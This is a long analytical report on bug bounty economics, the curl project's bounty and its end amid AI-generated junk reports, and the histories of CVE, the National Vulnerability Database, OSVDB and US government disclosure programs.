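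Sridhar and Ng infer from a low elasticity that researchers mostly want something other than money, such as experience or reputation, and that companies with small budgets can therefore still benefit from bounties. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may already be finding nearly all the easy bugs they can, so paying more for those bugs would achieve little even if researchers wanted the money. They also note that hunters surveyed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), covered in a later section, named rewards among their most important motives. If reputation is the main attraction, a platform could offer it without paying, but if the low elasticity reflects a shortage of easy bugs, it is not evidence either way about whether people would work for free.

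### More researchers, few new findings

The covid-19 pandemic let researchers study what happens when many more people join a bounty platform at once. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compares activity on Bugcrowd from March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021. In the spring of 2020, many people had lost their jobs or were on leave, and some of them took up bug hunting.

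Submissions rose 151 percent, from 21,157 in 2019 to 53,098 in 2020, but the number of distinct vulnerabilities rose only 23 percent, about as much as the year before. In public programs, valid submissions more than tripled, from 5,417 to 17,429, while distinct vulnerabilities went from 1,109 to 1,145. Nearly all the additional valid submissions in those programs described bugs that somebody else had already reported.

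The confirmed rate, which is the share of submissions that were valid, counting duplicates, rose slightly from 45 to 49 percent. An operator who looked only at this rate and participation would have thought the spring of 2020 was a great success.

The chance that a valid report earned a reward fell from 36 to 16 percent, and the average payment per valid report fell by 66 percent to $122. The theory predicts this crowding when only the first finder is rewarded. It probably drove researchers away, although many also had jobs to go back to. Those who joined in the spring of 2020 made 89 percent fewer submissions a year later, compared with declines of 43 to 62 percent for earlier cohorts in their second year. Rewards also fell in unpaid programs, which award points toward a researcher's ranking. A valid report to one of these programs earned an average of two points in 2020, down from six to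 eight in earlier years.

Zrahia and colleagues argue that researchers would have found many more vulnerabilities if more companies had opened programs at the same time. That seems plausible, since the newcomers could initially enter only the public programs, and the number of those barely changed. If a platform recruits more reporters, the number of systems open to testing therefore has to grow too.

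### What carries over to new and unpaid platforms

The launch surge for a new bounty on HackerOne comes from researchers who already have accounts and are looking for new targets, so the curve that Maillart and colleagues found doesn't show how a new platform attracts its first participants. Sridhar and Ng found that a company's revenue and fame made almost no difference to the number of reports it received. This is encouraging for small companies that join an established platform, but much less so for an unknown organization that puts a form on its own website.

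The reward studies can't show what would happen if an unpaid platform began paying, either. An elasticity measures percentage changes, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Going from no reward to $100 may also change who takes part, and the Google data include no such increase. The next section covers what happened when the curl project did the opposite and removed its rewards.

In the Bugcrowd data that Zrahia and colleagues used for their 2025 study, 53 percent of the programs that never changed between private and public were unpaid. These received 27 percent of the submissions and 29 percent of the distinct vulnerabilities. Paid programs therefore received about three times as many submissions on average, but submissions to unpaid programs were no less likely to contain a new vulnerability. Companies that pay may also differ in other ways, such as having more software to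 test. Researchers also had a financial reason to contribute to the unpaid programs, because points there could earn them invitations to private programs that paid, which a standalone incident database can't offer.

Bug bounty participants spend most of their effort searching for bugs, whereas people who report incidents to a database usually know about them already and only have to write them up. Incidents also keep happening, so a database needn't run out of them the way a bounty runs out of easy bugs. A decline in reports that would be normal for a bounty could therefore be a sign of trouble for an incident database.

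The samples also lean toward programs that lasted. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) drew on two public lists of bounties, but some of the listed programs had disappeared by 2015, and the study covered the 82 that were still active. Even among surviving programs, researchers can explain little of why some do better. In Sridhar and Ng's model, measured characteristics such as reward, age, industry and revenue explain less than 4 percent of the variation in monthly reports. The model explains 39 percent once it allows each program its own fixed level of activity. This suggests that programs differ in lasting ways that matter a great deal to how many reports they receive. These differences may include design choices, but nobody had measured them.

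Nearly all these data also predate the spread of AI tools among bug hunters. Bugcrowd has since reported that its queue grew 334 percent in three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues. The pandemic is the closest earlier parallel, but about half of the extra reports then described real vulnerabilities that someone else had found first. Triagers could close those by matching them to an earlier report, whereas they have to investigate a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist.

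Wang and colleagues followed Google's program into September 2025. Total vulnerabilities kept rising and more new researchers joined, while Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. They could not separate the effects of the higher rewards from those of AI tools and other companies' new bounties, including AI-specific ones. The response to a higher reward could be much larger than it was in 2024 if AI lets a professional search ten times as much software in a week, or smaller if everyone uses similar tools and finds the same bugs.

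## The curl bug bounty before and after its rewards ended

The maintainers of curl did the opposite of Google. They paid for vulnerability reports for almost seven years, then stopped paying but kept accepting them. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, still leads its development. He estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that phones, cars, televisions and servers contain perhaps 30 billion copies. When the rewards ended on 31 January 2026, the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

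Nearly all the figures for this case come from Stenberg, who also does much of the triage and helps decide which reports count as vulnerabilities. Outsiders can check some of this work, because curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the project to publishing every report, valid or not, once the team has dealt with it.

### From BountyGraph to HackerOne

For some years, the Internet Bug Bounty paid for most of the security flaws people found in curl's library, as an interviewer noted to Stenberg in 2018. That September, the project launched its own program on BountyGraph, a new site where companies could sponsor rewards for software they used, and Stenberg announced it in *bug bounty?* (2018). The program ended within ten weeks. Stenberg explained in *to bounty or not to bounty* (2018) that BountyGraph had trouble getting companies to pay and shut down soon after it started.

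The curl project made its second attempt at a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. HackerOne listed the program before curl had announced it, and researchers who already had accounts there began reporting at once. The project received its first report of a genuine vulnerability within two days. After a month it had received 19 reports and paid two people, one $150 and the other $200. It didn't need to recruit corporate sponsors first, because the rewards were small and it already had some donations.

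Curl received 112 reports in the first year, six of which described real vulnerabilities. About 80 percent concerned things the rules excluded, such as the setup of curl's website, and many people reported that anyone could edit the project's wiki. Reports became less frequent over the year, as they usually do after a HackerOne launch. Donations grew faster than payouts, so curl raised the rewards, and later the Internet Bug Bounty took over paying them. By late 2024, the reward was about $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one.

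At that point Stenberg counted 477 reports since the launch. The team had confirmed 73 of them as vulnerabilities, or about 15 percent, and another 92 described ordinary bugs. Excluding the first year, the team had confirmed 67 of 365 reports, or 18 percent.

A few people did most of the useful work. The project had made 69 payouts to 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had received 25 payouts and about 35 percent of the money. Four others had been paid three or more times. The remaining 22 people shared 25 payouts, so 19 of them had found only one vulnerability each. A bounty like this could lose a third of its output if one person stopped reporting.

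The Stack noted that curl's HackerOne profile shows only $16,300 in payments, less than a sixth of the total. A study of bounties that relied on HackerOne's public pages would therefore greatly undercount curl's payments. The Internet Bug Bounty probably paid most of the rest through its own account.

### What a bad report costs

Reports got worse from the second half of 2024. By early July 2025, curl was receiving about two a week, and roughly a fifth were what Stenberg calls AI slop, long and confident accounts of problems that did not exist. About 5 percent of that year's reports had proved genuine by then, and the confirmed rate for all of 2025 was below 5 percent.

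Stenberg wrote that three or four of the security team's seven members worked on each report, each for half an hour to three hours. These figures are enough to work out the triage time per confirmed vulnerability.

| | 3 reviewers, 0.5 hours each | 3 reviewers, 2 hours each | 4 reviewers, 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per report | 1.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability at 15% | 10 | 40 | 80 |
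| Hours per confirmed vulnerability at 5% | 30 | 120 | 240 |

The fall in the confirmed rate therefore tripled the time spent on reports for each real finding, even if the time per report stayed the same. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others who work on it might have only three hours a week, and one elaborate false report could take up all three.

The confirmed rate had been about 5 percent in the first year too, and nobody proposed closing the program then. The bad reports of 2019 took only minutes each to dismiss. Suppose one person spent five minutes on each of the roughly 90 out-of-scope reports and six hours on each of the other 22. Each confirmed vulnerability would then have taken about 23 hours of review. If all 112 reports had needed six hours, it would have taken 112 hours. Bad reports take longer to dismiss when they are more convincing. "The better crap we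 get, the worse the problem gets," Stenberg said in 2024, before the problem was at its worst.

The Internet Bug Bounty paid curl 20 percent of each award for this work. If the average researcher reward of $1,220 was the other 80 percent, the project received about $305 per confirmed vulnerability. In the table's middle column, that comes to $7.60 an hour at a confirmed rate of 15 percent and about $2.50 at 5 percent.

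### After the money

When curl dropped the rewards, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, and in February 2026 the number of reports dropped substantially. But the team disliked GitHub's reporting system, which emailed out the full text of each report and gave them no way to publish invalid reports, label them or discuss them out of the reporter's sight. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, within four months of the last reward.

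| Period | Rewards and channel | Reports | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | Small rewards, HackerOne | 112 | 5% |
| April 2020 to late 2024 | Rising rewards, HackerOne | 365 | 18% |
| 2025 | Full rewards, HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | None, GitHub | Far fewer | Not published |
| March to May 2026 | None, HackerOne | More than one a day by May | 15–16% in April |
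| July 2026 | Closed to reports | None through the form | – |
| From 26 October 2026 | None, lesser flaws in public on GitHub | 45 from one AI scan | 11% for that scan |

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* in October that the made-up reports had practically gone by spring, although by then every report involved AI to some extent. In April he had said that 15 to 16 percent of reports were being confirmed, and that a much higher share than before were ordinary bugs. For an average week that month, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg's newsletter, records seven new reports and one confirmed vulnerability.

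curl has fixed vulnerabilities at a much faster rate since the bounty ended. The running total of security fixes was 176 at the January release, according to Stenberg, and 215 in September, according to Stenberg's *25 years on Apple computers* (2026). The October release fixed another 22. That makes about 60 in nine months, compared with 87 in nearly seven years of paying. Some of the 60 came from scans that AI companies and security firms ran on curl's code, so they don't show how much unpaid volunteers will do. They also can't show how many more a bounty might have brought in.

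These scans show that it has become hard to judge a source by the share of its reports that are confirmed. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues. One had been confirmed as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described.

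Five out of 45 is 11 percent, below the year's average. This is not quite comparable with the spring figure, because between the two curl had become stricter about what it counted as a low-severity vulnerability. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. One report like that probably matters more to curl's users than all five of November's.

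The team's workload grew even though the reports had improved. At six hours each, seven reports a week take 42 hours to triage, compared with about nine hours at the 2024 rate. Triage time per confirmed vulnerability was back to 40 hours, but the team was confirming four or five times as many vulnerabilities, and each one also needed a patch, a search for the release that introduced it, and a public advisory. In the triage-load formula, the number of reports had risen and no other term had fallen. Stenberg, who was already working 50-hour weeks, wrote in May that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

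The project next stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. The maintainers went back to reviewing features and ended the month rested. They had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no new companies signed up, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. It is unknown whether attackers gained anything from the break.

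Since 26 October, researchers have had to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub and report only the more serious ones privately through HackerOne. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg concedes that attackers get slightly longer to exploit these flaws and that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes outsiders will do some of that work. By 18 November the team had assessed all 45 of the scanner's findings, though 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

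### Whether money caused the junk

curl's own explanation was that the prospect of a reward tempted people to "make up 'problems' in bad faith," in the words of a project document quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The invented reports did disappear after the rewards ended. But the project's earlier history doesn't fit a simple version of this. Between 2020 and 2024 the rewards rose several times over, and the confirmed rate went up from 5 to 18 percent. The junk arrived only once AI had made a plausible report almost free to write.

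Bounties and AI together don't seem to be enough to explain the rise in curl's reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, and found that their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply. The comparison covers only the number of reports, so the other projects' reports may also have got worse. curl may have attracted more reports because it is better known. Stenberg suspects that money is a big part of the explanation but says it is still an open question why curl suffered more than other projects.

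The lull in February is weak evidence because the money and the platform had both changed. The return to HackerOne in March partly separates the two effects. curl was then on the same platform as in 2025, but without rewards, and the slop did not come back. However, AI models had improved in the meantime. When someone asked online what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and curl's decision to stop paying can't have improved the reports those projects receive.

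Programs that kept paying provide better evidence for curl's view. Most of the reports in Bugcrowd's three-week surge in March 2026 were false positives or low-quality AI output, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. On 1 October, Google suspended its open-source bounty, one of the two that Wang and colleagues had used as a comparison group. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, attributes the decision to a flood of AI submissions. Google said the vast majority of its automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027, according to Сизов (2026), in *Google заморозила свою програму винагороди за помилки з відкритим кодом*. Better AI tools were available to everyone by the autumn, yet a program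 that paid was still receiving many invalid reports while one that didn't pay received almost none.

Unlike an ordinary project, curl also bans people who send slop and ridicules them in public, which may deter them as much as the lack of a reward does.

Money probably attracted the invented reports once AI had made them easy to write. The rise in good reports came from better tools and would most likely have happened anyway.

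Stenberg had doubted in mid-2025 that ending the rewards would stop the flood of reports, because many senders believed they were helping. He was right about the volume, which stayed high after the rewards ended.

### Lost funding, filters and fees

If curl had kept its bounty, it would have lost the funding eight weeks later, when the Internet Bug Bounty paused payouts. The pool had awarded more than $1.5 million by then, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The program said its problem was a glut of real findings. Junk reports were a small burden because the volunteers had already filtered them out. The pause notice is still the newest version of the program's rules in HackerOne's archive.

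Node.js lost its bounty when the pooled funding ended, even though its report numbers were flat and its entry requirement already kept out newcomers. It still accepts reports but does not pay for them, and says it will reconsider if a sponsor offers dedicated funding. The pool had let volunteer projects offer rewards they could not have afforded themselves, but it also meant that one decision at HackerOne ended the rewards at several of them.

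HackerOne has since put its effort into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-funded program in which professional researchers use AI to search selected open-source projects, check what they find, and submit tested patches with their reports. Sherrets and Singh present it in *Patch the Planet* as an answer to the imbalance that led to the Internet Bug Bounty's pause. The program moves the work of triage from maintainers to the people who send the reports. But it is not open to everyone, so someone who finds a flaw by chance cannot take part.

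Programs that want to stay open to the public and keep paying rewards have mostly turned to reputation scores. HackerOne lowers a researcher's score when a project rejects a report as invalid, but Stenberg found this useless against newcomers, who can just open another account. Requiring a minimum score for entry avoids that weakness because a new account has no record. GitHub (2026) introduced such a requirement for its public bounty in July to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. It also cut the public reward for a critical vulnerability to a flat $10,000, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more, while a permanent invitation-only tier pays $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

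curl's payout records suggest what a filter like this puts at risk. Most of its reports come from people the project has never heard of, and 19 of its 27 paid researchers succeeded there only once. Some of them will have had good scores from other programs, but a strict threshold would have turned away the rest along with the junk.

An entry fee that the project refunds for valid reports would cost spammers more than careful researchers. With a $20 fee, someone who sends 100 reports, each with a 1 percent chance of a $500 reward, can expect to lose $1,980 in fees and win $500. Someone who sends one report with an even chance of being right risks an expected $10 for an expected $250. In a program without rewards, though, the careful researcher would risk the fee with no chance of a reward. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl in January, mainly because of the trouble of handling international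 payments and disputes, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He did not rule it out for later.

curl has had no comparable trouble with junk in the code changes that strangers propose. About 200 automated checks run on each proposal, and the maintainers needn't look at it until it passes. Vulnerability reports now often include working code that demonstrates the problem, so a platform could run that code before any person reads the report. That would have caught much of the slop of 2025. It would do less about the reports curl gets now, where the bug is usually real and the argument is over whether it endangers anyone.

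## Histories of vulnerability registries and government disclosure programs

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list of publicly known vulnerabilities, began in 1999 and is still growing. Several hundred organizations add entries to it, most of them by choice. One is the curl project, whose maintainers assign a public number to each report they accept as a vulnerability. The Open Source Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project that probably held more entries than CVE, closed in 2016. An auction site for vulnerabilities that opened in 2007 has also disappeared.

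Most of what is known about these registries comes from the people who ran them. A handful of histories can suggest why one registry lasted and another closed, but not how much difference any single decision made. Random crowds in Granovetter's model ended up very different by chance alone, and nobody can rerun the registries' histories to separate the effects of chance from those of decisions.

### A list that was useful to its first user

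CVE grew out of an internal project at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE used security scanners and intrusion detectors from several vendors, and each product had its own names for vulnerabilities. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes a 1991 flaw in a file-sharing system that appeared under three names in three sources. One scanner ran 13 checks for the whole file-sharing system, while one database had 20 entries for it and another had 4, so MITRE could not tell how many vulnerabilities there were. Another flaw reportedly had ten names (Route Fifty, *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats*, 2000).

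Matching every pair of *n* databases directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 sets of matches, while matching each database to a common list takes *n*. The two methods take the same number for three databases, but for ten, the common list takes 10 sets instead of 45. An organization with four or more tools could save work with a common list even if nobody else adopted it. Tool makers could also benefit, because each could match its product to the list once instead of to every competitor's product.

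MITRE filled its vulnerability list before asking the public to use it. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey et al., 1999) reports that the draft had 663 vulnerabilities by 28 April 1999, drawn from a public database, six scanning tools, a commercial intrusion detector and a well-known hacker site. The draft immediately allowed comparisons of coverage that had been very laborious. One security tool covered 30 percent of the list and another covered 41 percent, while the public advisories of CERT, an emergency response center at Carnegie Mellon University, covered 14 percent. Buyers would have found such comparisons useful, though a vendor with poor coverage had a reason to dislike them.

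Each entry consisted of little more than a number and a short description. Mann and Christey argued that security experts would never agree on a classification scheme in time, and that chemists had managed with Lavoisier's plain list of 33 elements for 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table. Baker and colleagues credit this narrow scope for much of the project's progress but acknowledge that it made the list less useful on its own.

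MITRE also recruited the companies whose products would have to carry the numbers. Their representatives joined academics and other experts on an editorial board that first met in May 1999 and voted on each entry. CVE opened to the public that September with 321 entries, fewer than half as many as the draft had. The board then included 19 organizations.

Board membership probably overstates early commitment. In October 1999, an employee of the security firm NFR, one of those organizations, wrote on the Firewall Wizards mailing list that vendors had not had "a lot of real input" and that the firm's appearance in the launch announcement had been a surprise. The number of products that used CVE is a better measure. By February 2000, nine organizations had built CVE into their products and eight more had said they would, according to press releases archived by the CVE Program. By March 2002,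 49 organizations had declared that 75 products were or would be compatible with CVE.

Government rules came after most of this early growth. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended CVE to US agencies in 2002, and in June 2004 a Defense Department agency began requiring certain security products to use CVE numbers, according to the CVE Program's *History*. The requirement gave companies that sold to the military another reason to adopt the list, though it didn't oblige anyone to report a vulnerability.

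### Letting vendors number their own vulnerabilities

For its first 17 years, CVE depended on MITRE to write nearly every entry, and a backlog formed early. In March 2002, the list had 2,032 official entries and another 1,994 awaiting review. The founders write in the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) that backlogs and long waits damaged CVE's reputation among open-source developers, some of whom still hold a grudge.

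In October 2016, the program began requiring its numbering authorities to publish the records for vulnerabilities in their own area, which for a software company usually means its own products. A few organizations were numbering authorities before then, but MITRE wrote the records. Authorities of last resort, including MITRE, now handle vulnerabilities that no other authority covers. The figures in the last column below are the program's totals multiplied by its percentages.

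| Year | Records published | Numbering authorities | Share written by volunteer authorities | Records left for authorities of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6,457 | 24 | 0% | 6,457 |
| 2017 | 14,644 | 78 | 50% | about 7,300 |
| 2020 | 18,364 | 144 | 58% | about 7,700 |
| 2023 | 28,961 | 354 | 79% | about 6,100 |

The number of records more than quadrupled in seven years, yet the central workload barely changed. In the triage-load formula, the number of reports grew, but so did the number of reviewers, because the new authorities supplied their own. Delegation probably also explains much of the rise in 2017. Software is unlikely to have acquired twice as many flaws in a year, so many of the extra records must describe vulnerabilities that the old system would not have numbered.

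Companies took on this work partly because it gave them control over when a record about their product appeared. It also saved time. Lisa Olson, who manages security programs at Microsoft and sits on CVE's board, says in the anniversary report that reserving a CVE number used to take days or weeks and now takes seconds. Microsoft was already writing security notices for its customers, so publishing a CVE record added one step to an existing routine.

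The program's growth rate is uncertain because the same report lists 24 authorities in 2016 in one place and 45 in another. By September 2024 there were 408, either 17 or about 9 times as many.

Delegation also lets a company decide first whether a flaw in its own product should get a number. The founders acknowledge that some organizations are still reluctant to disclose vulnerabilities promptly because they fear customer backlash. Growth in the total count of records doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities those organizations leave out.

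### The 2025 funding scare

Although hundreds of organizations now wrote the records, the core of the program still depended on one government contract. Several US agencies paid for CVE at first, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over the funding after the department was created in 2003. In April 2025, MITRE's contract nearly expired before CISA, a DHS agency, stepped in. This prompted efforts to set up an independent CVE Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). An official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the outlet that such a service should not depend so heavily on a potential "single point of failure." ENISA is also becoming one of the organizations that recruit and supervise numbering authorities.

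In late 2026, MITRE still ran the CVE Program's secretariat and CISA still sponsored the program, according to the program's contact page. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that a planned amendment to the annual US defense bill would write CISA's role into law. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

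The Internet Bug Bounty, like CVE, had depended on a single organization. CVE was luckier and got emergency funding, perhaps because so many security products would otherwise have stopped receiving new vulnerability numbers, but it did not gain a second source of funds.

### What 100,000 entries did to the National Vulnerability Database

In September 2026, forecasters expected CVE to publish 96,000 records by the end of the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had reached only 97,664 the next morning, but even that was twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the volume to AI-assisted searching.

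About 1.4 percent of these vulnerabilities are known to have been used in attacks, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed stable. If it holds for the newest entries, the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Some of the extra records would then be useful to defenders, but they would have to find the 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities among 100,000 entries.

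Many defenders relied on the National Vulnerability Database for details such as a vulnerability's severity score and the affected versions of the software. NIST has run the database since 2005, and its analysts add these details to each CVE record. Reporters don't submit anything to the database directly, so it has never lacked material, and its only difficulty is triage.

The backlog became public in early 2024. NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but they still fell about 6,000 further behind, based on CVE.ICU's count of new records. Another 45 percent increase in 2026 would have brought their annual output to about 61,000 records, but the number of new CVEs that year had already passed that total by mid-September.

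NIST attributed the problem to a 263 percent increase in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Published CVE records rose by 162 percent, from 18,364 in 2020 to 48,150 in 2025. The 2025 total is 262 percent of the 2020 total, so NIST may have mistaken the ratio for the increase, unless it was counting submissions that never became public records.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every vulnerability in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, those in software used by the federal government, and those in certain critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. It lists the rest as "Not Scheduled." It also dropped routine work on unfinished entries from before March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. In August, it asked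 the public 30 questions about how to modernize the database, with responses due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

CVE, which had delegated its work, coped better with the surge in vulnerabilities than the National Vulnerability Database did. But CVE's delegation may have made NIST's job harder. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that a "huge and growing" share of new CVE records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Without that, a company can't automatically check whether it uses the software. NIST has also begun relying on severity scores from numbering authorities, which means many vendors rate the severity of their own flaws.

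CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon pointed out to Starks that the CVE program could already measure many of the plan's proposed indicators of success but does not publish them. Until it does, outsiders can count records much more easily than they can judge their usefulness.

### Two registries that closed

The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) opened to the public on 31 March 2004, when CVE already had a large following. Its volunteers recorded much more about each vulnerability than CVE did and were early with new features. In *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned*, the maintainer Brian Martin, writing as Jericho (2020), recalls that they opened a directory of security contacts at software vendors ten years before HackerOne had one.

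| | CVE | OSVDB | WabiSabiLabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch | September 1999 | March 2004 | July 2007 |
| Early participation | 19 organizations on the board | Volunteer editors | Four vulnerabilities on sale |
| Funder | US government | Volunteers, later a security company | Private company |
| Yield | About 100,000 records in 2026 alone | More than 100,000 entries in total | Few documented sales |
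| Status in late 2026 | Running | Closed April 2016 | Closed |

OSVDB failed despite having plenty of content. It had more than 100,000 entries when it closed in April 2016, according to Softpedia (2016). CVE had announced about 63,000 in September 2014 and was adding well under 10,000 a year, so OSVDB was almost certainly the larger database when it closed.

In practice, however, it had stopped being a volunteer project. By January 2012, full-time employees of the company Risk Based Security were entering the vulnerabilities, according to WordDisk's *Open Source Vulnerability Database*. An observer who looked only at the number of entries would have missed this, because the database kept growing for at least four years after paid staff took over the work that the project had once recruited volunteers to do.

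The maintainers blamed security companies that used the data commercially without paying. In their closing statement, they wrote that several of them had struggled for more than ten years "at great personal expense." This is the free riding that the public-goods model predicts. Companies could also use CVE for free, but the government funded it, so it didn't depend on payments from users.

OSVDB's detailed records also took a lot of work to produce and were easy to copy, whereas CVE's short ones took little work. Most tool makers had already adopted CVE's numbers, so a second set was less useful to them. Any of these differences could explain why CVE outlived OSVDB, and two cases aren't enough to tell which ones mattered. The account of the closure also comes from people with a grievance. Risk Based Security sold its own vulnerability database, which outlived the free one, so some companies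 still found the information valuable enough to buy.

WabiSabiLabi, a Swiss company, tried to charge buyers from the start. Researchers submitted vulnerabilities, the company checked them, and approved buyers bid for them. But buyers can't judge what a vulnerability is worth without knowing the details, and a seller who reveals the details has given the product away. Even naming the affected software shows a skilled researcher where to look. WabiSabiLabi's checks could reassure buyers that a flaw was real, but only if they trusted a company with no track record. Unlike CVE, the platform was also useless until both buyers and sellers had joined.

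A successful vulnerability auction might not have made anyone safer. The highest bidder might not be the company that can fix the software, and a buyer who wants to exploit the vulnerability has reason to keep it secret. HackerOne's bounties avoid both problems because the company that owns the software is the buyer and sets the price in advance.

### From Hack the Pentagon to a federal mandate

Until 2016, people who found a flaw in a US Defense Department website had no official way to report it and risked prosecution for looking. The department's first experiment was Hack the Pentagon, a bug bounty that HackerOne ran on five public websites from 18 April to 12 May 2016. The department reported that more than 1,400 people registered, more than 250 of them sent at least one report, and 138 vulnerabilities proved valid and new. HackerOne counted 1,189 reports, so about 12 percent qualified.

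The pilot cost about $150,000, or a little under $1,100 per vulnerability, and roughly half of the money went to the researchers. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, estimated that a conventional outside audit would have cost more than $1 million, but nobody commissioned one to compare the findings.

The pilot didn't have to recruit researchers from scratch, because HackerOne already had a community of bug hunters and the Pentagon was an unusually famous target. Because the pilot was short and paid, it didn't show whether people would keep reporting without pay. In November 2016, the department opened a permanent disclosure program without rewards. By May 2021, it had received more than 29,000 reports and judged more than 70 percent of them valid, or about 380 valid reports a month, a large number for an unpaid program. The share of reports confirmed as valid was far higher than in the pilot,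 perhaps partly because the pilot's figure leaves out duplicates.

The Pentagon opened these programs by choice. Most civilian agencies had not followed by September 2020, when CISA issued its directive with the 180-day deadline. The directive also gave agencies two years to bring all their internet-accessible systems under their disclosure policies. CISA launched its shared reporting platform in July 2021. Bugcrowd was one of the contractors behind it, so agencies that joined could draw on an existing community of researchers, much as the Pentagon had.

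| Program | Period | Rewards | Valid reports | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon | April to May 2016 | Yes | 138 | No separate total |
| Defense Department disclosure program | November 2016 to May 2021 | No | More than 20,000 | No separate total |
| CISA's shared platform | July 2021 to December 2022 | Mostly no | More than 1,300 | About 1,100 |

By the end of 2022, CISA's platform hosted 40 agency programs. If all 40 had joined at the start, they would have averaged about 1.8 valid reports a month each. Many joined later, so the true average was higher and may have been close to the four a month that Sridhar and Ng found for the median program on HackerOne. Some agencies may still have received almost nothing.

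The directive created channels, and researchers used at least some of them, according to the platform's figures. Agencies also fixed most of the flaws researchers found. It is unclear how many of those fixes the directive caused, because agencies without a channel had nowhere to count reports, which leaves no reliable figure for the years before. Some people had probably emailed website administrators or told CERT, and agencies' own scans might eventually have found some of the same flaws. A few agencies had also opened programs before the directive, including the General Services Administration, whose technology office launched a bug bounty in 2017.

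The effect is harder to measure because the deadline applied to all the covered agencies at once, so there was no comparable group that started a year later to use as a control. Comparing them with the Defense Department doesn't settle the question either. The department received far more reports without an outside mandate, but it also has far more systems, and a famous contest publicized its program.

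CVE's history suggests that mandates have the most effect when organizations already have a reason to do what is required. The military required CVE numbers after tool makers had begun using them, whereas CISA's directive required reporting channels that many agencies had shown little interest in opening. For those agencies, the safe harbor may have been the most important part of the directive.

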